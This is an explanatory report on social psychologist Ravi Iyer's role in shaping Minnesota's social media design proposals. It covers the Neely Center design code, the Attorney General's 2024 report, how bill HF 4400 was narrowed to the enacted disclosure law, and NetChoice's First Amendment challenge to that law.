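# Ravi Iyer's Role in State Laws on Social Media Design, Including Minnesota's

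## The design code and the Attorney General's report, 2023 to February 2024

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist and former research manager at Meta. He argues that governments should regulate the design of social media platforms, not what people say on them. He helped write the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2024), then helped design the bill that became the state's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act later that year. In 2023 he had already made many of the same proposals through the Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making, part of the University of Southern California's business school. He is the center's managing director.

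In *A Design Code for Big Tech*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, Iyer told Hendrix (2023) that he went to Facebook to work on political polarization. He had studied the subject with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and had helped a friend start a technology company, Ranker. About six months after he arrived, the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had wound down its polarization efforts, so he moved to problems the company was still willing to act on, such as elections. As a research manager, he asked users whether their definition of hate speech matched Facebook's, and often it didn't. His last team was the one that built the news feed. He joined it because he had decided that the teams policing harmful posts were mostly dealing with problems caused by other people's product decisions. He spent a little over four years at the company.

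### Ranking by engagement

A platform has far more posts for each user than that user will ever read, so software has to put them in order. In engagement optimization, the software uses past behavior to predict how likely the user is to click on each post, react to it, comment on it or keep watching. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, a post with a 5 percent chance of drawing a comment will rank above one with a 40 percent chance of drawing a like. The user's next actions inform later predictions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the problem as one of maximizing short-term engagement.

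Iyer objects that a reaction does not necessarily mean approval. People comment on posts that anger them and watch videos that upset them, so an insult that starts a fight scores well. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office pointed out that much bullying also happens in comment threads, so a system that rewards comments favors the places where bullying often occurs. The office added that small groups of very active and relatively abusive users produce a large share of the engagement the software learns from.

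In a July 2024 op-ed for the Boston Globe, which Rausch and Iyer later reprinted, Iyer wrote that he had helped produce dozens of internal reports on Facebook's feed algorithms. He said he and his colleagues found that optimizing for engagement often increased users' exposure to harassment, misinformation and graphic content, and that the company kept doing it to compete with rivals like TikTok. The op-ed is a firsthand account, but it contains no numbers from those reports. The Attorney General's Office described the link between rewarding comments and bullying as experimentally proven, but it cited a Wall Street Journal article for the experiment and gave no size for the effect. Iyer also said that many other companies had found the same things, in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a discussion of a paper on alternatives to engagement ranking.

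### Filtering a message or stopping it

Companies usually respond to harmful posts with content moderation, removing, restricting or demoting posts based on their content. Iyer has called this a "dead end." He told Hendrix he meant that moderators face the same problem every day, not that their work is worthless. Borrowing an image from the journalist Maria Ressa, he compared moderation to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back.

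In the op-ed that Rausch and Iyer reprinted, Iyer contrasted content moderation with design-based regulation. If a stranger wants to send sexual messages to a 14-year-old, content moderation lets him write to her and relies on software or a human reviewer to judge each message and block any that break a rule before she opens them. A first message asking how school was would break no rule. Under design-based regulation, the platform would check whether the two accounts have any connection. If they had none, it would not deliver his message, whatever it said, unless she had changed her settings. Iyer argued that such rules raise fewer free speech concerns because they don't depend on content.

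The default also stops a new teammate or a distant cousin from getting in touch, and it does little about a man who first persuades a girl to accept a friend request. But it is practicable. After Britain introduced its Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of rules on children's privacy and safety online, Instagram stopped adults from privately messaging minors who did not follow them, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The office cited no measurement of the change's effect on unwanted contact.

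Iyer also makes a political argument for the approach. In *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*, an article from USC Marshall, at his own university, he says people agree that users need protection from harmful content but disagree about which content is harmful. He thinks people are right to worry about giving either companies or the government the power to decide.

### The design code

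By late October 2023 the Neely Center had turned these ideas into a published design code with nine recommendations. Its scholars drew on internal company work and outside studies, and consulted technologists, academics and civil society groups, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Continues Its Leading Ethical Voice*. Iyer described the main contents to Hendrix:

- Platforms should rank posts by quality and not by engagement, especially in important conversations.
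- Users should be able to state what they do and don't want to see, and platforms should follow those wishes even when the users' clicks point the other way.
- Rate limits, meaning caps on how much one account can do in a given period, should keep small groups from dominating a discussion.
- Default settings should protect privacy, which matters most for minors.
- Children's versions of a product should do without features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which had become less common in Britain under its code.
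- A child's phone should signal to apps that a child is using it. The parent decides when to buy an adult phone, and no app has to check an ID or estimate anyone's age.
- Companies should publish the results of product experiments, in which they give groups of users different versions of a feature and compare what happens.

Iyer compares the design code to a building code. A builder is not responsible for every bad thing that happens in a building, but is responsible for choosing flammable materials. He likens optimizing for children's engagement to using such materials. A company that stops on its own may lose users to competitors that continue, and a common minimum standard would remove that disadvantage.

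The Neely Center announced that the first signers included academics from USC, New York University, Notre Dame, Berkeley, Brown and Yale, along with Haidt, the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Justice Law Project and people who had worked at Twitter, Facebook and Google. Iyer also named Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021. Not all the signers were independent of Iyer. The Psychology of Technology Institute, which also signed, is a joint project of the Neely Center and Berkeley's business school. Few people from free speech groups had signed by October 2023, although Iyer said several had given comments.

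The center took no position on whether companies should adopt the code voluntarily or governments should impose it. Iyer himself supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress that would give platforms a general duty to protect minors, but he wanted it to be more specific. He told Hendrix that a vague duty would invite lawsuits and that a state attorney general could abuse it, for example by treating LGBTQ material as harmful to children.

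### The report for the Minnesota Legislature

Minnesota's Legislature had already directed the Attorney General's Office in 2023 to evaluate how technology companies and their products affect Minnesotans' mental health, with a focus on children, to review laws elsewhere, and to recommend policy. Attorney General Keith Ellison released the report on the deadline, February 1, 2024, with a press release from his office, *Attorney General Ellison releases report on social media and AI's effect* (2024).

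Iyer says he helped write the report, and Ellison confirms this in the foreword. Ellison wrote that a one-time grant from the Legislature had allowed his office to bring Iyer in "to research and help write this report," and he credited Iyer's ideas, research and writing. Alex Barkley, a law clerk, drafted the section on existing legislation, but Ellison did not say who drafted the rest. The endnotes cite the design code and other work by Iyer, so the report is better read as an official adoption of his ideas than as an independent evaluation of them.

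The office argued that particular design choices were hurting a substantial number of people, so the average effect of social media on young people was the wrong thing to look at. It acknowledged studies on both sides and did not claim that social media harms young people on average. Iyer had made the same argument to Hendrix. He recalled a figure from Facebook's leaked research that Instagram harmed about 30 percent of teenagers with body image issues, and a reply that it helped 35 percent. He said the benefit to the second group was no comfort to the first. That is a good reason to remove a feature that hurts some people and helps nobody, but if the feature also helps some people, somebody still has to weigh what they would lose.

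The harms in the report are bullying, unwanted graphic or sexual content, envy, manipulation by strangers, misuse of personal images, compulsive use that cuts into sleep, and algorithmic bias. Most of the numbers come from surveys. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office took results of Meta's internal surveys from a 2023 lawsuit by a group of states. In those surveys, 28.3 percent of Instagram users reported witnessing bullying or harassment within seven days and 8.1 percent reported being a target. Among users aged 13 to 15, a similar share reported witnessing it (27.2 percent), but more reported being targets (10.8 percent). In the same age group, 8.4 percent had seen self-harm content in the past week, compared with 6.7 percent of all users. In a separate study of Utah adolescents, 26 percent had had an unwanted conversation online and 17 percent said a stranger had tried to meet them.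 The office gave no sample sizes for these figures.

Iyer relies on one figure in particular about contact by strangers. His op-ed states as fact that one in eight Instagram users under 16 experiences unwanted sexual advances on the platform, whereas the Attorney General's report states only that one in eight said they had. The office took the figure from a Wall Street Journal article by Jeff Horwitz, published on November 2, 2023, about internal research at Meta. It did not give the number of people surveyed, the wording of the question or the period it covered, and one in eight in a week would be a very different finding from one in eight ever. It also did not date the survey, so a reader can't tell whether the teenagers answered before or after Instagram restricted messages from adults.

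A survey like this can find things that a company's enforcement figures miss, such as messages that teenagers never reported. The office made a similar point about bullying, which often relies on coded language or private history that an outsider would not recognize. But self-reports depend on memory and on what each person counts as an advance, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Self-reports also can't show what caused the experience. Even if the one-in-eight figure is exactly right, some of those advances may have come from classmates, whom a rule about strangers would not stop.

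The report has fewer experiments, which are better evidence of causes. In one, which Meta called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on posts for a random sample of users. Showing the counts led to 2 percent more negative social comparison, a small effect. The project produced stronger evidence about defaults. When users had to turn on the setting themselves, 0.72 percent hid the counts, compared with 35 percent who left them hidden when Instagram made that the default. Iyer and the office cared so much about default settings because almost nobody will use a protection they have to find in a menu.

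The office wrote that its recommendations "leverage" the design code, and most of them have a clear counterpart in it.

| Recommendation in the report | Counterpart in the code, as Iyer described it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Turn off infinite scroll, autoplay and similar features by default for minors | Yes |
| Make accounts and posts private by default | Yes |
| Limit engagement-based ranking | Yes |
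| Set public rate limits for new, untrusted accounts | Yes |
| Disclose the results of product experiments | Yes |
| Identify minors through settings on their devices | Yes |
| Survey users about their experiences on each platform | A separate Neely Center project |
| Let users reach their contacts' posts from other services | Not mentioned |
| Limit device use in schools and teach responsible use | Not mentioned |

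The report is more exact than Iyer was in the interview. The office proposed rate limits that accommodate what about 90 percent of users do, with higher limits only for trusted users who can show a need. It also proposed that platforms stop using comments and viewing time to promote "sensitive" material, but it would still allow likes, as a sign of what people actually want. That distinction is debatable, because a like is also a form of engagement, and in his op-ed Iyer listed likes among the signals that platforms pursue at the expense of quality.

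The word "sensitive" also causes a problem. Iyer describes the design code as content neutral, but a platform can't treat posts about health or politics differently without first identifying them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recognized this and wanted users' perceptions, not the government, to determine what counts as sensitive. If that failed, it would apply the limit to every feed. It also proposed banning the distribution of sexual images without the consent of the people in them, which is a rule about content.

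The office drew lessons similar to Iyer's from other laws. Vague duties had attracted lawsuits, including one that led a federal judge to block California's version of the British code in 2023. Overly detailed rules could also backfire. A law requiring chronological feeds, for example, would reward people who post constantly. The office also concluded, based partly on private conversations held by one of the report's authors, that broad reporting requirements had changed little, including the risk assessments that the European Union demands of large platforms. It expected that even design rules might be challenged in court, so it advised lawmakers to write the law so that if one part was struck down, the others could survive. Zack Stephenson, who chaired the Minnesota House Commerce Committee, said on the day the report was released that he wanted to enact its recommendations "as quickly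 as possible." His bill, HF 4400, followed before the end of the month.

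## The Minnesota bill and how it was narrowed, February to May 2024

On February 28, 2024, Stephenson introduced HF 4400, the *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2024). It would have turned much of the design code into binding law for any social media platform with more than 10,000 monthly users in Minnesota. In *Bill Summary H.F. 4400* (2024), Nathan Hopkins, an analyst in the House's nonpartisan research department, traced the bill largely to the Attorney General's report. Iyer also contributed to the text. In the op-ed that Rausch and Iyer reprinted, he refers to provisions "we included in our original draft."

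### What HF 4400 would have required

The bill's first requirements concerned how platforms rank posts. A platform would have had to let users mark, within two clicks, whether a post was of high or low quality and whether it matched what they had asked to see. Its software would then have had to favor posts that fit the user's expressed preferences and that a "varied set of account holders" rated highly. The bill defined a varied set as people with "different behaviors and histories," so approval from one like-minded group would presumably not have been enough. Preferences counted only if users expressed them deliberately and specifically. Viewing time, comments and reshares did not count, and the definition did not mention likes. These rules follow the design code's advice to rank by quality and to respect what users say they want.

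The code also recommended rate limits, and HF 4400 included a formula for them. An account less than 30 days old could message, invite, comment or otherwise engage with other people no more often each day than the median account did. For all accounts, the platform had to set a threshold two standard deviations above the median. It could let people exceed that threshold but had to reduce their effect on others. Replies to someone who had clearly started and welcomed the exchange could exceed either limit. Hopkins explained that new accounts got the stricter cap because the most active accounts are often newly created "burner" accounts.

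On a hypothetical platform, the median account sends 2 messages a day and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely accounts differ from the average, is 30. A new account could send 2 messages a day, while an established account would reach its threshold at 62 (2 + 2 × 30).

A few heavy senders are enough to produce a standard deviation that large. If 99 of every 100 accounts send 2 messages a day and the other sends 300, the standard deviation is about 30. If the heavy senders double their output to 600, the standard deviation rises to about 60 and the threshold to about 120. An account sending 100 messages a day, which was over the old threshold, would now be under it, even though only the heavy senders changed their behavior. A limit based on what 90 percent of users do, which the Attorney General's Office had proposed, would be 2 in both cases.

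The cap for new accounts could instead be too strict. Most people probably send no friend requests on a typical day. If the median is 0, new members can't send any, which makes little sense when they have no friends there yet. HF 4400 did not specify whether platforms should count inactive accounts or average over a longer period.

Under HF 4400's default privacy settings, only friends and friends of friends could find a user's account, send it messages or comment on its posts. The platform could not reveal the user's location beyond direct connections, feed the user's posts or face into generative AI models without explicit consent, or nudge people to share more widely. The design code also recommended protective defaults, but Iyer had said they mattered most for minors, and the bill applied them to adults as well. The recommendations he described in 2023 included nothing like the AI rule.

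Other protections were optional. Users could have asked for a service without endless feeds, autoplay, ranking that optimizes for time spent, visible like counts or non-urgent notifications. Phones and computers would have had to offer the same choice for every platform on the device, and to turn the protections on automatically where parental controls were active. This applied the code's idea of letting a child's device identify the child. The protections were off by default for everyone else, so few people would have turned them on, judging by what happened when Instagram let users hide like counts.

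Platforms would also have had to publish information including how they judged quality, how much people at different percentiles messaged and posted, and the results of product experiments on 1,000 or more users. The requirement to publish experiment results came directly from the code. Anyone injured by a violation could have sued for damages, and a platform could have owed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Iyer had not listed private lawsuits among the code's recommendations, and in 2023 he had worried that a vague federal duty would invite litigation.

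### Iyer's presentation and the objections

The House Commerce Committee heard the bill on March 4. Only Iyer and Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, testified, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Commerce Finance and Policy Committee Minutes* (2024). Singleton opposed the bill. The House also published *Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, an unsigned set of slides supporting it. The slides are almost certainly Iyer's, since their author mentions having worked at a platform for more than four years, and Iyer gave a presentation at the hearing and had spent more than four years at Meta, according to the House's news report.

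Iyer told the committee that people join a platform to talk to their friends and don't realize that anyone in the world may be able to contact them. In the slides he conceded that the bill would not stop bad things from happening online. He argued that it would outlaw design choices that companies knew to be harmful and let more responsible platforms compete on equal terms.

He also replied to a list of "misconceptions" that closely match the complaints in *HF 4400* (2024), a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA dated the letter March 14, for a House Judiciary Committee hearing, but its opening still refers to the March 4 hearing, so an earlier version had probably circulated by then.

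The most common objection was that the bill was vague. Singleton predicted that platforms afraid of lawsuits would restrict too much and leave users with a "bland or unvaried online experience." CCIA argued that the bill defined the activities subject to daily limits so loosely that they might include a platform's whole service. Iyer assured legislators that companies could implement every provision, and said he could point to existing work that would comply if companies rolled it out more widely. He was well placed to know, although he named none of that work in his slides. But a company can build a feature and still not know whether it has satisfied the law, and HF 4400 did not specify how varied a "varied set" had to be, or how much weight its ratings should have relative to a platform's other signals.

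The word "quality" drew similar complaints. Iyer replied that the bill deliberately left users to define it and platforms to ask them. That is a good answer to the fear that officials will decide which posts are good, but it is less reassuring for people with unpopular views. *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, a post on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, warned that marginalized groups might see their posts rated as low quality. HF 4400 made that possible because a post had to please a varied set of people as well as the person reading it.

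Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thought the ranking rule would disable most recommendation algorithms. He wrote in *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400* (2024) that platforms would seemingly be unable to offer anything a user had not expressly sought. Iyer replied that platforms would still have algorithms, which would aim at what people explicitly ask for. The bill's text mostly supports him, since it barred platforms from promoting unrelated material only where the purpose was to maximize engagement. The text is less clear about what a platform should have shown someone who had never stated a preference.

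Withrow and CCIA called the rule for devices technically infeasible. Withrow added that it would amount to a national mandate because operating system developers could not build it for just one state. Iyer did not respond to this in the slides.

Some opponents treated the rate limits as limits on any use of the service. The Chamber of Progress claimed in *Worst Constitutional Violations* that HF 4400 capped how long people could spend on a platform. CCIA's *HF 4400 / SF 4696 Undermines First Amendment Protections Held by All Minnesotans* (2024), a handout for legislators, warned that the bill could cut off isolated people who rely on social media. Iyer answered that people could read as much public content as they wanted, and that nobody has a right to dominate other people's experiences by posting and messaging a lot. He was right that the bill did not limit reading time. Its limits applied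 to actions that reach other people, such as messages and comments, although its definition of engagement as any "utilization" of a platform made the bill easy to misread.

The Chamber of Progress had a stronger objection, that the bill had no exemptions for people who make their living on social media or for accounts that issue health and safety information. HF 4400 limited "disseminating user-generated content to users" without specifying whether a post that reaches 10,000 people counts once or 10,000 times. If it counts 10,000 times, a city that opened an account to issue flood warnings would have reached its limit with the first warning.

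Iyer fully accepted one objection, that privacy defaults restrict network effects. Network effects make a service more useful as more people can reach each other through it. CCIA gave the example of LinkedIn, where strangers write to each other about jobs. Iyer answered that users care about their experience, not the network. He cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 33 percent of teenage girls thought public accounts had a negative effect and 22 percent a positive one. The survey is weak evidence about adults looking for work. Users could change the default settings, but few people do.

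CCIA also asked how welcome contact could begin if the defaults blocked it for everyone. Read literally, the bill would have blocked friend requests between two Minnesotans with no friends in common until one of them changed a setting. Iyer noted in the slides that users could start conversations themselves, but that doesn't help when the recipient has the same defaults.

All these groups also argued that the bill violated the First Amendment. The Chamber of Progress called the ranking rules compelled speech because they would make platforms apply an editorial policy written by lawmakers to their feeds. Withrow cited a federal appeals court that had upheld an order blocking a Florida social media law, partly because the law interfered with how platforms curate their feeds. Stephenson replied at the March 4 hearing that he had written his bill differently from the laws courts had struck down.

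Iyer's list of misconceptions has no entry on compelled speech. His usual argument is that design rules don't depend on content, and HF 4400 never required platforms to favor particular subjects or opinions. But his opponents argued that the order of a feed is itself the platform's expression. If so, a rule about that order interferes with speech even when it is neutral about subjects. The default against messages from strangers is easier to defend, because it doesn't affect the order of the feed and the recipient can lift it. No court had to rule on either provision of HF 4400, because the Legislature dropped both.

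### From design rules to disclosure

Legislators first removed private lawsuits from the bill. On March 14, the House Judiciary Committee adopted an amendment from Harry Niska, a Republican, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Judiciary Finance and Civil Law Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024). The version posted four days later, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law but kept the design rules intact.

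The Senate narrowed its version much further. Senator Judy Seeberger had introduced a companion bill, SF 4696, in early March. On April 2 it still contained the ranking rules, daily limits, privacy defaults and a private right of action, according to *S.F. No. 4696* by Senate lawyer Syverson (2024). In a letter that day, *SF 4696* (2024), CCIA repeated its objections. On April 8 Senate counsel drafted an amendment that deleted the entire text and put back only definitions and disclosure duties (Minnesota Senate, 2024).

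Seeberger offered that amendment at the Commerce Committee's hearing on April 9, and the committee accepted it on a voice vote. She then removed a requirement to explain limits on new accounts, because her amendment had already deleted the limits. Representatives of the Chamber of Progress, TechNet (another trade group) and the Attorney General's Office testified. The Minnesota Senate's *Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee Minutes* (2024) do not list Iyer as a witness. The committee laid the bill over, setting it aside without voting on whether to pass it.

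Neither HF 4400 nor SF 4696 got a floor vote of its own. The social media provisions were instead part of SF 4097, a large commerce bill that also covered subjects such as medical debt and aerosol dusters. The Senate had passed its version on April 4, before Seeberger's hearing. On April 15, six days after Seeberger had given up binding design rules in the Senate, the House substituted its own language and passed the bill 70–61. That version still required ranking to follow users' preferences and privacy settings to be strict by default, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *House passes commerce policy bill packed with proposed consumer protections*.

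The Senate rejected the House version, and the two chambers appointed negotiators. The bill's history in the Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 4097* (2024) lists Stephenson and Seeberger among them. The negotiators reached a deal on May 8. On May 15, the Senate defeated a motion to reject the deal and then approved it. Plural Policy's *SF 4097* (2024) gives May 17 as the date the House passed the final version and May 21 as the date Governor Tim Walz signed it.

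| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Ranking by expressed preferences and quality | Dropped as a rule; platforms must explain their own methods |
| State formula for rate limits | Dropped |
| Privacy defaults, including consent for AI use | Dropped |
| Optional protections against endless feeds and autoplay | Dropped |
| Private lawsuits | Dropped |
| Disclosure of product experiments | Kept |
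| Enforcement by the attorney general | Kept |
| Disclosure of a platform's own limits per hour, day, week and month | Added |
| Disclosure of time spent and how often users receive notifications | Added |

The act also kept its name. In *Act Summary Chapter 114* (2024), House researchers Pampuch, Eleff and colleagues still described it as imposing "prohibitions and requirements" on platforms, although what remained was a list of things platforms must publish. HF 4400 had referred to how platforms assessed "users' perceptions of the quality of content." The enacted section, the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, refers instead to how a platform "assesses the quality of content." This small change may matter because Iyer had wanted users to define quality, and the new wording could require a company to describe its own standard.

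Iyer wrote in the Boston Globe's *Surgeon General wants social media limits* (2024) that some provisions, such as making it harder for strangers to contact minors, "did not survive because of industry opposition." The timing fits, since Seeberger's amendment followed weeks of hostile letters and testimony. But the trade groups had also opposed the disclosure requirements. CCIA argued that they would expose sensitive business information and give bad actors a "playbook" for evading platforms' policies, and TechNet thought they would likely violate the First Amendment. The Legislature kept them anyway, so industry opposition can't fully explain the cuts.

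Fear of losing in court is another plausible reason. The Attorney General's Office had warned in February that design rules might face a constitutional challenge, and requiring disclosure may have looked safer. But the Senate minutes don't record a reason for the amendment, and the House's account of the May 8 deal, *Lawmakers strike deal on commerce policy, consumer protection package* (2024), doesn't mention the social media provisions. Iyer, who did offer an explanation, had wanted the stronger bill.

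The bill's breadth probably made it easier to attack. Iyer's example of a lost provision concerned strangers contacting minors, but HF 4400 applied that default to adults too. If it had covered only minors, CCIA could not have used its LinkedIn example. In the same op-ed, Iyer suggested that future bills might focus more narrowly on banning features such as infinite scroll and aggressive notifications for minors.

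## What the enacted law requires and the lawsuit against it, from July 2025

The disclosure law took effect on July 1, 2025. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope; Exclusions* (2024), it covers social media platforms that have more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in Minnesota and either do business in the state or target people there. A company can work out who is in Minnesota from the addresses people supply, their phones' locations or their internet addresses.

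The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* describes a social media platform as a service where people create, share and view each other's posts for a "substantial purpose" of social interaction, sharing or networking. It excludes search engines, email, workplace messaging, portfolio sites for creative professionals, and streaming services and games where chat is a side feature. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, listed the services it believes the definition covers in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a later case: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube, Reddit, Pinterest, Discord, Tumblr and Nextdoor.

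### The five disclosures

The Minnesota Legislature requires each platform to post five kinds of information on its website, where the public can easily find it:

- The maximum number of times a user can message, comment, post or otherwise affect other people in an hour, day, week and month, and whether the platform reduces the influence of very active accounts before they reach the maximum.
- How the platform assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how much weight it gives them in ranking compared with other signals.
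- How much account holders at eight percentiles, from the 10th to the 99.9th, do each of these things, and how much time they spend on the platform.
- How the platform decides whether a notification is time sensitive, and how many notifications of each kind people at those percentiles receive.
- Descriptions of all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, with some of the results.

None of these disclosure rules requires a platform to change its product. A company that lets people send 500 messages an hour can continue if it publishes the number. The ranking disclosure does not require a company to publish its code, but it could be more embarrassing. A company that ranks mostly by viewing time, comments and reshares would have to explain that it gives little weight to what users deliberately ask for.

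Platforms must report time-sensitive notifications separately from others. A notification is time sensitive only if the user has welcomed that sort of content and it quickly loses value. For each type, they must give eight percentiles for the whole day and for each of the eight hours between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. That makes 144 numbers, 128 of them about the night. The overnight numbers would show how often a platform sends alerts while most people are asleep, although the law doesn't specify which time zone to use.

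The law defines a "user" as a person in Minnesota, so the threshold for disclosing an experiment appears to be 1,000 Minnesotans. If one in every 100 of a platform's accounts belongs to a Minnesotan, a random test would need about 100,000 accounts to reach it. But the law doesn't define "product experiment" or give a start date, so read literally, it covers a test of a button's color or an experiment run ten years ago.

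A bigger limitation is that a company has to publish only results about how much people view or engage with content that they call high or low quality, that fits or conflicts with their expressed preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. It does not have to publish results about how people feel, such as Instagram's finding that visible like counts led to slightly more negative social comparison.

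The same goes for Project Mercury, a 2019 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, cites a Reuters report that Meta ended the study even though one of its researchers thought it showed a causal effect. If a company ran a similar test on enough Minnesotans today, it might have to describe the test, but it could leave out the finding about depression.

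### What percentile figures reveal

Averages don't show how unevenly people use a platform. The 99.9th percentile is the level that only one account in 1,000 reaches or exceeds. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, the median is 2 messages a day, and the 99.9th percentile is 900. The 100 most active accounts each send at least 900 messages a day, for a total of at least 90,000. The less active 50,000 each send at most 2, for a total of at most 100,000. The top 100 accounts therefore send at least nine-tenths as many messages as the less active half combined, and possibly many times more.

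Figures like these would help anyone who wanted to revive the rate limits that legislators dropped in 2024. If the 90th percentile on the hypothetical platform were 12 messages a day, a daily limit of 12, the kind the Attorney General's Office had proposed, would leave at least 90,000 accounts unaffected. Outsiders can't make that calculation unless the company publishes the figure.

But percentiles don't identify the heavy senders or show whether anyone wanted their messages. The top 100 senders might be harassers, or shops answering customers. The law also doesn't require separate figures for teenagers, the group Iyer and Attorney General Keith Ellison worried about most. It sets daily and hourly periods for notifications but no period for messages or comments, so one company could report a day's activity and another a month's. Because the figures cover "all platform account holders," a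 platform with many abandoned accounts might report a median of zero.

### Enforcement and compliance

Under the enforcement section of the Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Digital and Data Privacy*, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by investigating and suing platforms. Injured individuals cannot sue, and the section specifies no penalty. The disclosure section doesn't provide for audits or set how often companies must update their figures, so outsiders would find it hard to detect wrong or outdated numbers.

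It is unclear whether any platform has complied. On the day the law took effect, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025) reported that companies were scheduled to start sharing the information. Neither that article nor MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota's social media health warning law* (2026), published ten months later, reported whether any company had.

In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed that June in the separate case, Ellison's lawyers wrote that social media companies "refuse to share data integral to better understanding the public health crisis." They did not link this to the 2024 law, and they left the sentence out of their revised brief in July. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that platforms have broken the law and no evidence that they have complied with it.

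### NetChoice's lawsuit

NetChoice sued Ellison in federal court in Minnesota on June 30, 2025, the day before the law took effect. Its lawyers include Floyd Abrams, who represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case. The case went to Judge Nancy E. Brasel, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025).

NetChoice's main claim is that the law compels speech. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, says the law uses transparency "to compel speech, curb editorial discretion, and coerce publishers." NetChoice compares a ranking algorithm to a newspaper's editorial process, which the government could not order the newspaper to reveal. NetChoice also claims First Amendment protection for algorithms designed to urge people to stay and engage, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment,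 NetChoice Argues*. If a court agreed, designing algorithms this way, the practice Iyer most wants to regulate, would count as an editorial choice.

Ellison told the Minnesota Star Tribune that companies had "tested powerful and addictive new algorithms and features on Minnesotans effectively in secret." That is a good reason to want experiments published, but it doesn't resolve the constitutional question. His office has addressed compelled disclosure in more detail in the separate case over a 2025 law requiring mental health warnings, and many of the same arguments would apply here.

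### Factual disclosures and compelled opinions

A court would first have to decide how strictly to review the law. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact and discipline him for omitting it. As the Minnesota Attorney General summarizes the test, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome.

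*Zauderer* is about commercial speech, such as advertising and product information. Ellison's lawyers argue that social media is a commercial service because users accept advertising and the use of their data in exchange for access. X's terms of service describe almost exactly that exchange. The lawyers also cite a decision upholding a New York City rule that made restaurants post calorie counts. If the court instead treated Minnesota's disclosures as ordinary compelled speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

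The percentile figures and interaction limits look a lot like calorie counts, because a company can measure how many notifications it sends at 3 a.m., and people can accept the number without agreeing on whether social media harms teenagers. They also shouldn't be unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*, where what matters most is whether a disclosure discourages or drowns out the speaker's own message, since a page of statistics on a company's website doesn't interrupt anyone's feed. The experiment disclosure is harder to defend on this point, because a company that has to publish every large test might run fewer of them.

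An explanation of how a platform judges quality is less clearly factual. NetChoice can compare it to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large platforms to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, reasoning that it went beyond facts about a product and made companies express views on contested political subjects.

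Minnesota's law has no list of controversial categories, and it refers only to posts that break the platform's own rules. A company could also answer the quality question without discussing politics, for example by explaining that it surveys users or demotes posts with misleading headlines. These features make Minnesota's law easier to defend than California's, although a platform that treats some news sources as more reliable than others would have to explain a judgment that many people dispute.

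The Ninth Circuit's decision also doesn't bind a court in Minnesota. Ellison's lawyers cite *Volokh v. James* (2025), in which the appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, treated a neutral requirement to disclose moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. That decision doesn't bind Brasel either. The lawyers acknowledge that neither the Supreme Court nor the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions do bind her, has defined "purely factual."

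### Pressure on the feed

Second, NetChoice claims the disclosures are an indirect way to control feeds. Paul Taske, its associate director of litigation, told the Star Tribune that the law pressures websites to change how their algorithms distribute posts, and that the government can't force such changes either directly or indirectly.

He was relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate and arrange posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere simply to get a mix of speech it likes better. Ellison's lawyers overstate *Moody* when they cite it as treating those state laws as regulations of commercial speech. The justices cited *Zauderer* for the parts of the laws that required platforms to explain moderation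 decisions, not for the rules about what appears in a feed. That distinction still helps Minnesota, because its law requires explanations and doesn't regulate what appears in the feed.

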